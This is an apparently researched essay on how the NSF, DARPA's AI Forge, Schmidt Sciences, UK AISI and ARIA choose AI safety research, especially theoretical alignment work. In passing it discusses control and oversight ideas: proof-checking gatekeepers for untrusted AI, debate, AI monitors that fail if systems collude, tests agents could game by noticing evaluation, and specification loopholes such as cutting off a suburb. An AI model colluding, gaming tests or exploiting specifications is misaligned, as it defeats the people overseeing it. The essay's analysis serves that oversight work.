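*How high quality do you think the grants the NSF will make*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised private funders for using well-connected specialists and deciding fast, and was pessimistic about the quality of NSF grants. But using well-connected specialists mostly helps applicants within reach of their connections, while an NSF panel at least has to read proposals from strangers.

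Peer review does not necessarily work against theory either. The programme officer must consider NSF reviewers' advice but need not follow it, so no reviewer has a veto. In the earlier model of noisy scores, averaging several independent opinions helped proposals that were hard to evaluate, and the Future of Life Institute's panel of scientists gave MIRI two grants. An applicant with a theory of agency would have had more trouble with what the NSF required her to write than with peer review.

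### The criteria in order

The NSF judges proposals in every science on two criteria, and a proposal must satisfy both. One is intellectual merit, the potential to advance knowledge. A proposal to define trust between an agent and its successor might have done well on this criterion, since reviewers also consider whether an idea is original or potentially transformative. A logician could have confirmed that Löb's theorem rules out the most natural definition and that finding a better one would be an advance.

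Broader impacts are benefits to society, which for the NSF include better science teaching, wider participation in science, national security and economic competitiveness. A university theorist could have pointed to the students she would train. She could also have argued that keeping self-improving machines safe would benefit everyone, but a reviewer who did not expect such machines would have given this argument little weight.

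Reviewers also ask whether the team is qualified and has the resources it needs, and whether the plan includes a way to assess success. MIRI's staff could have cited their papers on the subject to show they were qualified. Assessing success would have been harder, because it isn't clear what result after three years would show that a definition of trust was the right one.

The 15-page project description had to contain four sections written for this programme, and the NSF would return a proposal without review if any of them was missing.

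1. **Components.** Applicants had to describe the system's learned parts and explain why they suited it. An idealised agent has no learned parts, so the theorist would have had to pick a real system. She might have chosen a warehouse robot whose controller is retrained every month, and treated each new controller as the successor of the last.
2. **Rationale.** Applicants had to state in plain language what safety meant for the whole system, either mathematically or in terms of measurements, and why it mattered. For the robot, safety might mean never entering a space where a person is standing. The theorist could not have stated a definition of trust at this point, because producing one was the purpose of her project.
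3. **Safety plan.** This section covered the conditions under which the system would be safe, and an automatic or partly automatic way to establish how far it had the required properties. Some of MIRI's work could have helped here, because Fallenstein and Kumar's scheme for approving a program's next version is automatic.
4. **Validation.** Applicants had to plan to test their techniques through simulation, prototypes and integration with an actual learning system, which could be a small one. For a Synergy project, the plan had to include an experiment on an actual learning system, or the NSF would return the whole proposal unreviewed.

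The theorist could therefore have competed for, and perhaps won, $800,000 with a project about robots that approve their own software updates. The NSF had some interest in that subject. Michael Littman, who directed one of the divisions behind the programme, told Federal News Network that the outstanding problem was how to build software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to its data. He wanted to borrow safety principles from bridges and aeroplanes. But in such a project, the general question of what it means to trust a successor would have served mainly as motivation.

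### An alignment worry in engineering terms

In its call, NSF wanted developers to prevent silent failures as well as obvious ones such as crashes. The silent failures included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a problem alignment researchers would have recognised. Open Philanthropy had described almost the same danger in its 2021 call.

The NSF treated this as another way a system can violate its specification. Engineers can work on it without deciding whether a machine really has goals, as long as someone can write down what the machine must not do.

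A self-driving car travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle needs v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. An engineer can define the car as safe whenever the gap is at least that long, then add a supervisor that monitors the learned driving program and brakes before the gap becomes too short. If the supervisor checks ten times a second, it needs another 2 metres, because the car covers that distance between checks. The proof that this car will not hit the obstacle uses only school physics, and it holds whatever the learned program's goal is.

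The proof assumes that the brakes slow the car at a certain rate. On ice, the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 200 metres to stop. The NSF asked applicants to state such assumptions for this reason, and reviewers can then identify any they doubt.

In *No Bad Surprises*, Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to human norms. One of their examples is a self-driving car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones. They attribute such surprises to a "misalignment" between the norms an agent follows and those its designers expect, and propose refining the agent's specification to reduce them.

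This translation leaves out anything that nobody knows how to specify. A rule about stopping distances applies to a car whatever its goals, but there is no comparable formula for an honest answer or a trustworthy successor.

The NSF also excluded some research that is very easy to judge. It would not fund projects that made systems safer mainly by raising their accuracy on standard tasks, or projects that defended systems against attackers. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, made adversarial machine learning one of its preferred subjects in 2025. The two funders therefore disagreed about which easily judged work to support, even though Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for the NSF's programme.

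### What won

In 2023 NSF announced 11 awards totaling $10.9 million, an average of about $991,000 each. The awards can be sorted by subject, though a project on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could fit under robotics or general methods, depending on its main use.

| Subject | Awards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots, control or power grids | 7 | Stress tests for self-driving software (Virginia); a supervisor that intervenes when a robot is about to act unsafely (Princeton) |
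| Generative AI | 2 | Mathematical assurances for systems such as ChatGPT (Harvard); checking the safety of programs that generate sequences (UCLA and Illinois) |
| General learning methods | 2 | Detecting data unlike anything seen in training (Wisconsin) |

Fewer than a fifth of the NSF's awards were about generative AI, whereas Open Philanthropy had limited its 2021 call to deep learning. All the NSF winners were universities or university research institutes, although other research nonprofits could apply.

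One of the engineering projects shows how loosely applicants could read the criteria. In *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania said that people often take "end-to-end" safety to mean a guarantee for the full system. His team took it to mean a loop between design and use. A four-legged robot would train for foreseeable problems, go out into unpredictable terrain, and bring back data on anything its training hadn't covered. Data from slipping on a patch of oil should be more useful than data from hours of walking on flat ground, and the team wanted a theory of how much more.

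"I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni said. That is a sensible attitude to robots, and losing a few provides the feedback that Karnofsky found missing from MIRI's plans. But Matni's method was not designed for the systems Yudkowsky fears, whose first serious failure would leave nobody able to try again.

The NSF does not seem to have announced the second round's winners together, but much of the list can be reconstructed. Grantees from both rounds met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 for the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. The programme lists 21 short talks by grantees, nine with titles that match none of the first 11 projects. University and project pages confirm that several of these nine projects received their awards in 2024.

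- University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records $1,499,417 for robots that help older people live at home. That is $583 below the limit.
- CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists a Purdue project to test and repair self-driving software in near-collisions. It also lists a Georgia Tech project, led by a control theorist, on combining two approaches to machine learning.
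- Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, reports $800,000 for networks that learn from data about connections, such as links between people or accounts.

*NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025), from the Illinois team, defines safety as "Performance Assurance against Hazards", meaning that a network should keep working when somebody disturbs its data or the data change. Researchers studied this sort of reliability long before the programme existed. The project may be good science, but it could also be a case of the relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy in 2017.

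Two of the nine talks came closer to alignment: the one by Saisubramanian's team, and one by Daniel Brown of Utah on guarantees for systems that learn what reward to pursue. None of the 21 titles mentions agent foundations.

NSF gave mathematical proof and measurement equal weight in this programme. It accepted evidence from analysis backed "empirically and/or with mathematical proof", and it funded theory. The Harvard project's speaker at the workshop talked about the impossibility of strong watermarking, which means hiding a signal in AI-generated material that nobody can remove. The Nebraska and Augusta project was about assessing autonomous systems with both yes-or-no verdicts and quantities, according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

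The requirements favored fields that already had precise specifications, simulators and reviewers who knew how to use them. Control engineers had been proving things about aircraft for decades, and they could fill in all four compulsory sections without changing what they studied. Machine-learning researchers who studied chatbots had the models but often lacked a definition of safety that they could use in a proof. Agent foundations researchers had proofs but no system to apply them to. The pattern may also partly reflect who applied, which the NSF does not seem to have published, but the wording would have encouraged engineers to apply.

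### The grantees' own doubts

Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, organised the 2025 workshop partly to "broaden the scope" of the programme. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), acknowledges that most grantees came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking software) or the engineering of computer-controlled machines. Alur therefore also invited researchers in machine-learning theory and in language.

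The participants found safety easiest to define for machines that move. Their definitions ranged from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". A mathematician can work only with the first, but much of what people want from a chatbot or a medical adviser is closer to the second. Some participants also thought that a model which gives the right answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. That is an important admission from this group, because a specification of behaviour alone cannot detect such a model. Theorists who worry about deception have a similar complaint.

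Proofs can cover the worst case, but they become impractical as networks grow and often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning. A popular test case for verification is a family of networks designed to prevent mid-air collisions between drones and other aircraft. *Science of Safe AI* acknowledges that strong bounds on the behaviour of large language models are difficult to achieve in practice.

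Statistical guarantees work better for complicated systems. If a car completes 30,000 independent simulated journeys without a collision, its makers can be about 95 per cent confident that it crashes on fewer than one journey in 10,000. But the guarantee assumes that real journeys resemble the simulated ones, and participants warned that such assumptions may not hold in practice. They also noted that a system built for an exaggerated worst case may be so cautious that it is less safe.

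One of the four working groups discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, a subject the original call had excluded. Another asked for shared benchmarks and competitions containing many kinds of safety problem. The programme had been too narrow, and the grantees responded by bringing in more machine learning and more tests. The group on safety analysis also thought moral concerns should be central to that analysis.

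They made a good case that government should fund safety research, because companies find it hard to earn anything from safety and so give it a lower priority. The same argument applies at least as strongly to agent foundations research, which has no product to improve.

### Support in 2025 and 2026

The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now labelled "Archived", and the programme's last deadline was in January 2024. Its grants to the Purdue and Georgia Tech projects run until September 2027. The NSF still funds safety research through its ordinary programmes. In September 2025, Michigan State University's *Research Roundup* (2025) announced $268,000 for Sijia Liu's work on making large language models safer and more reliable.

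Safety has been a smaller part of the agency's broader plans for AI. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, lists explainability and robustness among many topics in basic research. When NSF and two companies put $100 million into AI institutes, the agency highlighted mental health, new materials, education, drug discovery and collaboration between people and AI. By October 2026 the agency was replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website to comply with an executive order. NSF's *Super Intelligence* put the agency's spending on the field at more than $700 million a year. The $10 million a year once planned for safe learning systems would be about 1.4 per cent of that.

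NSF grants have also become less secure. The American Institute of Physics counted more than 1,700 grants that the NSF had terminated since January 2025. In April 2026, the NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley because researchers had allegedly failed to disclose foreign money, which they denied having, according to Grant Witness (2026). Neither source connects these decisions with AI safety. The decisions still matter to an applicant choosing between funders, because one attraction of a government grant was that a university could rely on it for three or four years.

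The nearest thing to a successor programme is AI Forge, which DARPA announced with the NSF on 1 June 2026. Its 15 research challenges fall under interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, so the subject that the NSF excluded in 2023 is now one of the three areas. The NSF says the programme aims for breakthroughs for national security.

Concern about alignment is more explicit this time. In the roadmap, DARPA distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralisation, where something learned in training goes wrong in a new situation. Applicants can also work on secure enclosures for agents that may be untrustworthy, and on tests that an agent cannot beat by noticing that it is being tested. These topics are much closer to Open Philanthropy's 2025 list than to the control engineering that won in 2023.

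Different people chose these challenges, however. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped to agree them at a workshop in January 2026. They presumably know which failures would hurt them soonest. The organisers want "fast-paced" projects and plan to revise the challenges every six months, so the list might change five times during a three-year theoretical project to define trust.

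## What Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute required

AI Forge's organisers agreed on their challenges with AI companies and defence agencies, while Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, wanted to interest more academics in the risks of advanced AI. Schmidt Sciences told researchers running experiments to show that their tests measure something important. UK AISI described alignment as a set of problems that economists and mathematicians already know how to work on. Either approach could stop a funder from paying only for research whose results are easiest to count.

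### Schmidt Sciences' first awards

According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), 27 projects shared the $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The foundation wanted "concrete, implementable technical methods" for testing large language models.

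The project titles that Schmidt Sciences lists fit this aim. Two projects are about contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training. Another 19, from a separate group, are about inference-time compute, the extra calculation a model does while working out an answer. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received a $300,000 award in 2025 to study whether language models, like people, reason towards conclusions they already favour. None of the 46 titles mentions agent foundations.

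Like the NSF's grantees, Schmidt Sciences argued that companies have too little incentive to do basic safety research. The foundation also wants methods that new technology will not quickly make obsolete. That would suit agent foundations, since a theorem about ideal agents still holds when a new model comes out. But the foundation's main complaint was that existing tests were poor, and it expected its first grantees to produce better ones.

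### Six criteria in the 2026 call

For its next call, which closed on 17 May 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered two sizes of grant, both lasting one to three years. Tier 1 grants were for up to $1 million, and Tier 2 grants were for $1 million to $5 million or more. Staff and outside reviewers applied the same six criteria to both tiers but held Tier 2 proposals to a higher standard.

| Criterion | What reviewers asked | How a proposal to define trust in a successor might do |
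|---|---|---|
| Fit with the agenda | Does it engage with the agenda's questions? | Fairly well, since one question is what weak overseers can verify about stronger models |
| Scientific quality | Is it sound, and will the findings generalise? | Well, if the mathematics is good |
| Potential impact | Is there a plausible argument that it would reduce risks from frontier systems? | Badly, if reviewers doubt that real systems will resemble ideal agents |
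| Feasibility and scope | Does the work fit the budget and the time? | Uncertain, because nobody knows how long a good definition takes to find |
| Team | Do its members have the expertise and enough time? | Well, if the theorist works on little else |
| Cost effectiveness | Is the budget reasonable? | Well, because she needs little besides a salary |

The list does not exclude theory, and individual researchers anywhere in the world could apply, which the NSF had not allowed. However, the foundation preferred collaborations among several investigators and laboratories, and it was considering grouping projects on the oversight of superhuman systems to speed up experiments. Experimenters can divide models and datasets among themselves, but a theorist may have only one or two potential collaborators in the world.

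For Tier 2, the foundation prioritized projects that were clearly the lead investigator's main focus. This was a sensible protection against the relabelling that had worried Open Philanthropy.

### Why a measurement was not enough

One common reason Schmidt Sciences gave for rejecting proposals was that they offered a benchmark, tool or evaluation "without a credible validity argument". Without that argument, a project could be what the foundation called non-competitive even if it produced precise numbers.

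In its research agenda, Schmidt Sciences asked for construct validity, meaning that a test measures the property it claims to measure. The professor in the earlier example classed a reply as deceptive if it contradicted information the model had been given, and found 50 such replies in 1,000 conversations. If she then asked the model about the same facts directly, in a setting with no incentive to deceive, and it got 30 of the 50 wrong again, those 30 replies would probably be failures of memory, and the rate of deception would be nearer 2 per cent than 5. Her original confidence interval of 3.6 to 6.4 per cent excluded 2 per cent, and a larger sample would only have narrowed it around the wrong figure.

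A test has predictive validity if its scores predict what happens outside the test. In 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave Stephen Turner and colleagues $3.4 million to study how closely AI benchmark scores in biology track capabilities in real laboratories, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. If a model answers written questions about viruses better than other models but is no more helpful to people in the lab, a government that relied on the score would restrict the wrong model.

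Schmidt Sciences also wanted tests to stay informative once developers optimise for them. A company that trains a model on examples resembling an honesty test may improve the model's score without making it more honest.

Reviewers of legible work can easily take a clear graph as a sign of an important result, and the demand for a validity argument corrects this mistake. In the earlier model, a reviewer judged experiments with an error of 0.5 and funded those with a score above 1.25. Suppose she still assumes an error of 0.5, but so many benchmarks measure the wrong thing that her real error is 2. She will then fund 29 per cent of the proposals instead of 13 per cent, and their average value will be 0.53 instead of 1.45, well below the value of 1 that she thought she was requiring. These numbers are invented, but any reviewer who makes the same mistake faces this danger.

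A validity argument is partly conceptual work. To defend her test, the professor must explain what deception is and why forgetting doesn't count, and a philosopher could help her. The agenda also includes questions that agent foundations researchers would recognise, such as when it makes sense to say a model has a goal. Schmidt Sciences defined a goal as whatever a system's behaviour shows it reliably steers towards. A theorist who accepts this definition has something to test on current models, but one who disputes it would have to argue against the agenda in her application.

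Vague methods were another reason for rejection. The foundation wanted applicants to name experiments, analyses and comparisons rather than write "we will explore". Applicants also had to explain what people would learn if the project failed. This requirement could suit theoretical work quite well. A researcher studying trust between an agent and its successor could propose three definitions and check whether each avoids both the problem posed by Löb's theorem and the problem of an agent that puts off its task forever. If all three failed, the researcher could publish the reasons.

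But a researcher would need the three definitions before applying to the foundation. Finding them might be the hardest part of the research, and under the foundation's rule she would have to do it without its funding. A professor can do this in her salaried time, but an independent researcher would first need something like one of Open Philanthropy's short planning grants or the Long-Term Future Fund's support for individuals.

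Schmidt Sciences had a scientific reason for preferring experiments on overseeing superhuman systems. It thought most research on the subject had been theoretical, and that models had only recently become capable enough to try the proposed methods. If that is right, more theory would have added more untested ideas. This reason would hold even if reviewers could understand the theory, but it would not apply to a subject that still lacks basic definitions.

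Schmidt Sciences promised applicants a decision in summer 2026. By mid-November it did not seem to have announced the awards in its news, although it had named 28 fellows in another AI programme in October, so it isn't yet clear how strictly reviewers applied the rule about validity. Meanwhile, it had joined Google DeepMind, ARIA and others in a funding call on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. That call offered about $10 million in grants of roughly $300,000 to $1 million, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

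### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

UK AISI launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Geoffrey Irving, who was then the institute's chief scientist and now leads Resolution, called alignment urgent and under-resourced. Amazon's cloud business contributed £5 million in computing credits, as Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported. Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, ARIA and the Canadian AI Safety Institute were also among the first partners. A later £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from other new partners brought the total to £27 million.

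UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five, so the actionability criterion, which called for "clear, tangible outputs", mattered a great deal to theorists.

Applicants first described their problem in up to 500 words and their deliverables and timetable in up to 500 more. They also listed the five most relevant publications, patents, preprints or products that they and their collaborators had produced. UK AISI researchers, acting as research sponsors, judged the quality of these summaries. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on the plan and the budget. To prevent advocacy, UK AISI excluded the sponsor from the final assessment and gave it to a separate panel.

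This help could be very valuable to a theorist, because a specialist would learn her idea and show her how to explain it. But most applicants were rejected before they could receive it. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Only 101 reached the second stage, and 60 of those won grants. About seven in eight applicants were therefore rejected on the basis of a short summary, and those whose ideas were hardest to explain had to pass the first stage without a specialist's help.

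UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that the institute had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies. The institute welcomed independent researchers and would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the grant. Career changers could apply, but they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had already delivered work in the field.

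| | Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | UK AISI's Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of grant | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Length | 1–3 years | 6–24 months |
| Independent researchers | Could apply | Could apply, usually with a host organisation |
| Preference between solo work and teams | Several investigators and laboratories | None |
| Stated preference for experiments | Yes, on oversight of superhuman systems | None |
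| If the project fails | Applicants say in advance what people would learn | Funders may stop paying or ask for a partial refund, unless there are valid reasons |

UK AISI's funding rules were harder on slow research than Schmidt Sciences' were. UK AISI normally paid grantees monthly, after they had done the work, provided they reported on agreed milestones. A university can wait for its money more easily than a two-person nonprofit can. UK AISI agreed milestones separately for each project, so a theorist could perhaps have promised to test one definition by March rather than to find the right one. The time limit was a more serious problem, because grants lasted at most two years and the theorist wanted three.

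UK AISI says its other grants, including the Challenge Fund, also follow a two-stage process. It encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the Challenge Fund and to its systemic safety programme to apply to the Alignment Project.

### Alignment as a problem in other people's fields

The most distinctive feature of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* is its arrangement by discipline. Its eleven areas are ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, beginning with information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory.

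Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires, and how a weak computer can check the claims of a powerful one it doesn't trust. Debate between AI systems, which Irving helped to propose in 2018, is one such way of checking claims. Suppose two systems disagree about the sum of 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of the numbers. She asks each system for the sums of the first and second halves, and checks that they add up to the total it claimed. Since the totals differ, the systems must disagree about at least one half, so she repeats the question for that half. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and she looks it up to see which system was wrong.

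Questions about medicine or law do not divide so neatly. In a newer version of debate, one system makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The existing proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks researchers to prove that exponential time is unavoidable or find a counterexample. Mathematicians can work on this problem without having an opinion about superintelligence, and their colleagues can check the answer.

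UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* does something similar with contracts. Suppose an owner knows one thing his worker can do, which costs the worker nothing and brings in £30, but doesn't know what else the worker can do. If the owner pays a third of the takings, the worker can be sure of £10. The worker will switch only to something that brings in at least £30, so the owner keeps at least £20. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that contracts of this kind are the best choice when the owner knows so little, provided the worker can do nothing that would severely harm the owner. UK AISI wants economists to remove that condition, since nobody can assume it of a powerful AI system, and to find the best trade-off between preventing harm and keeping the system useful.

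Open-source game theory, another topic in the same area, is about programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two such programs each gain by cheating the other, though both would do better if neither cheated, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise cheats. Both will cooperate, even though the reasoning looks circular. A proof that both cooperate would lead each program to cooperate, and the formal system they share can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. This work is very close to agent foundations, where the same theorem prevented an agent from trusting its successor. UK AISI has a practical interest in programs that can cooperate this way, because a safety plan in which AI systems monitor one another fails if they collude.

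UK AISI also drew on Vanessa Kosoy's research, which had divided MIRI's reviewers in 2016. Some theories of ideal agents use a Solomonoff inductor, a predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data, but no computer can run one. In *Learning Theory*, UK AISI cites Kosoy's work and asks for a substitute that real machines could run, with proofs about how well an agent using it would learn and plan.

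The institute did not always require practical results. For estimating the probability of rare failures, it said it would be pleased even with a "galactic algorithm", one far too slow for anyone to use. A funder with that attitude would not reject a result such as logical induction just for being slow.

UK AISI said it chose the areas on its list because the safety community was underrating them (UK AISI). It also hoped to attract specialists who had never considered alignment. Two of its advisers, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, argued that systems under attack or strong optimisation need provable guarantees, since testing can miss an input that an adversary will find (UK AISI).

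The agenda reflected its writers' expertise, as Open Philanthropy's had. UK AISI acknowledged that many of its questions concerned debate and related methods because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. In this case, the reviewers' familiarity with those methods helped theoretical research. This supports the claim that funders prefer what they know, but it also suggests that the preference doesn't always favour machine learning. A funder could change which kind of research it favours by hiring people with different expertise.

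### Who came in and what stayed outside

The awards give some support to the claim that such calls widen the field. One went to a team including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, leading economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour. Their plans include studying how deciding what an AI system remembers or forgets could influence what it does. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a project on the data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

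The call probably widened the range of disciplines more than the range of people. Surya Ganguli, who shares an award with the physicist Eva Silverstein, had already received money through Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and has received money from Schmidt Sciences. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. UK AISI's rules required assessors to consider conflicts of interest, but the same distinguished researchers still appear across funders that are supposed to offer applicants separate chances.

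Silverstein and Ganguli's project also shows why it can be hard to tell whether a specialist has taken up safety research or just presented existing work as safety research. They are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might help developers steer models away from dangerous solutions. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and models better. If the predictability proves useful, the grant will have brought real expertise into alignment, but if only the speed proves useful, UK AISI will have paid for research that a company might have funded.

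A theorist of trust could have applied under complexity theory by treating herself as the weak verifier and the successor as the powerful prover, and she would have had a good chance of finding a competent reviewer. But this would have changed her question, because a verifier checks one answer at a time, while an agent that hands over control has to decide whether to rely on choices that nobody will check. The restated problem may be more useful, and UK AISI's researchers evidently think it is, but solving it would not answer her original question.

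The agenda has a short entry for people whose ideas fit no discipline. It covers "moonshots" that might define new paradigms, and its suggested reading includes Kosoy's recent work. UK AISI included the entry because it was uncertain whether existing approaches would work at all. The entry lists no specific subproblems, while the one on debate lists ten. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* tells readers not to take such differences as a sign of importance, and says the institute is open to problems it has not listed. Still, an applicant with 500 words can answer a listed question much more easily than justify a new one.

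It may be impossible to write a detailed call for research that nobody has yet described clearly. Arb Research, which surveys technical AI safety with funding from Coefficient Giving, tries to include early and illegible research but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Its reviewers had trouble finding less legible work even though they were not awarding grants or enforcing milestones.

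UK AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants.

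## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the funding of formal guarantees

UK AISI had a panel make the final assessment of its applicants. ARIA, one of AISI's partners in the Alignment Project, put one person in charge of a £59 million programme and let him build it around an idea he had been developing for years, that a powerful AI system should act only when it can supply a proof that the action is safe. Few panels would have found this idea easy to judge, so the programme shows what can happen to unusual theory when the person choosing the projects already believes in it.

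### Reviewers without a vote

The UK Parliament created ARIA, and the government's science department sponsors it. A programme director at the agency designs a research programme, then chooses the projects that will carry it out. ARIA (2024) requires at least three expert reviewers, including at least two from outside the agency, to score each full proposal. They discuss it with the director, but none of them can advance or reject it. The director recommends a set of projects that should work well together, defends the choice at a formal meeting and needs the chief executive's approval. A director with a conflict of interest hands the proposal to a colleague.

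UK Research and Innovation, which runs the country's research councils, gives its panels much more power than ARIA does. The panels agree a score for each application, and applications are then ranked or sorted into tiers by score, according to UKRI's *How we make decisions*. An application that divides the panel will probably finish in the middle. ARIA expects good proposals to "spike", excelling on some criteria and doing badly on others, and a director can pick a proposal that only one reviewer liked.

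ARIA kept peer review, but only as advice. The NSF's programme officers can also overrule their reviewers, but its call for AI safety proposals did not commit applicants to one officer's theory of how to make AI safe. At ARIA, the programme director's preferences shape both the plan and the choice of projects.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, had an unusual background for the director of a government research programme. He was a software engineer who had worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA, he had spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is reliable. In December 2022 he posted a draft of his plan on LessWrong, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, cautioning that it was only "probably worth the reader's time". Four months later, people who had pieced the plan together from conversations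 with him posted a longer explanation. The two posts received 80 and 167 points, according to LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture*.

ARIA published Dalrymple's programme thesis in February 2024, fourteen months after the draft. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper he and others wrote for academics, followed in May. Work that began on a forum had become the basis of a government programme before most academics had a paper on it to review.

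### How the gatekeeper was meant to work

Dalrymple's starting point was that evaluators testing a model can ask it only a finite number of questions, and users will ask others. He wanted a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe outcome would stay below a stated limit for every starting condition in an infinite family. In ARIA's original thesis, he proposed to provide this guarantee with a "gatekeeper" that would work in four steps.

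1. **World model.** Experts, with help from AI, describe mathematically the part of the world that the system will affect, including what they do not know about it.
2. **Specification.** People state, also in mathematics, what must not happen and how small its probability must be.
3. **Proposal and proof.** A powerful AI proposes a controller or an action, together with a certificate, which is a proof that the specification holds in the world model.
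4. **Check.** A small program, simple enough for people to verify, checks the certificate. If the check fails, the action does not go ahead and a simpler backup controller takes over.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a false proof will fail the check whatever the AI's motives were.

Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's main examples. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a regional grid is supplying 1,000 megawatts, and an AI proposes switching off a spare generator for half an hour to save fuel.

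According to the world model, demand will not exceed 1,060 megawatts in that time. Eight plants can together supply up to 1,100 megawatts, and the largest supplies up to 180 of that. A battery can add 150 megawatts for the half hour. Each plant has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. The specification requires the chance of a shortage to be below 1 in a million.

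The AI's proof first considers losing the largest plant. The other seven and the battery could still supply 1,100 − 180 + 150 = 1,070 megawatts, which is enough, so a shortage would require at least two failures. Eight plants make 28 pairs, and each pair has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together, so the chance of a shortage is at most 2.8 in 10 million, which is within the limit. The AI must also show that the grid can recover afterwards. The spare generator takes 20 minutes to restart, so the backup controller can bring it back before the battery runs down. The checker confirms each step, and the generator shuts down.

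If the battery could supply only 130 megawatts, losing the largest plant would leave 1,050 megawatts, and the chance of a shortage could be as high as 1 in 10,000. No valid proof would exist, so the checker would reject any proof the AI submitted, and the backup controller would leave the generator running.

### What a correct proof can miss

A proof about a model guarantees nothing about a world that differs from the model. Suppose the model leaves out a 1 in 100,000 chance that a storm will knock out the two largest plants together. The real risk of a shortage is then about ten times the limit, even though the proof is correct.

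Dalrymple replied that the model should describe a family of possible worlds and the proof should hold in all of them. The grid's engineers could stop assuming that failures are independent and allow any connection between them. The chance of two or more failures might then be as high as 4 in 10,000, because the plants might always fail in pairs, and the checker would not allow the generator to be switched off. This protects the region from the storm, but it means paying for a spare generator all the time. If the modellers allow for enough uncertainty, the AI may be able to prove almost no action safe. Dalrymple also wanted software to compare incoming data with the model and raise an alarm when they diverged, which helps if the divergence appears before the damage.

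These replies are fairly convincing for power grids, because engineers understand how grids work. Dalrymple looked for applications in which scientists already agreed on the basic facts and small errors did not swamp the predictions. ARIA's most ambitious goal, a combined model of all the processes critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe, was much harder. The model would have to include people, companies and other AI systems, and nobody has equations for those as good as the ones for a generator.

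The specification can also be wrong. If it requires only that supply match demand, the AI can satisfy it by cutting off a suburb, since that lowers demand. One of Dalrymple's example specifications limited the chance of harm to anyone who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing. But if nobody else is running the grid, doing nothing would black out the whole region, so hardly any harm the AI caused would count.

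Dalrymple did not expect anyone to get the wording of a specification right the first time. He wanted specifications to have version control, which programmers use to track and review changes, so that people could correct them as they found gaps. ARIA also funded six projects on social and legal questions. In one, Markus Brill of Warwick is studying how to combine different people's views of acceptable risk. Even so, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter inviting applications to the programme, Ammann (2026) wrote that getting specifications right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

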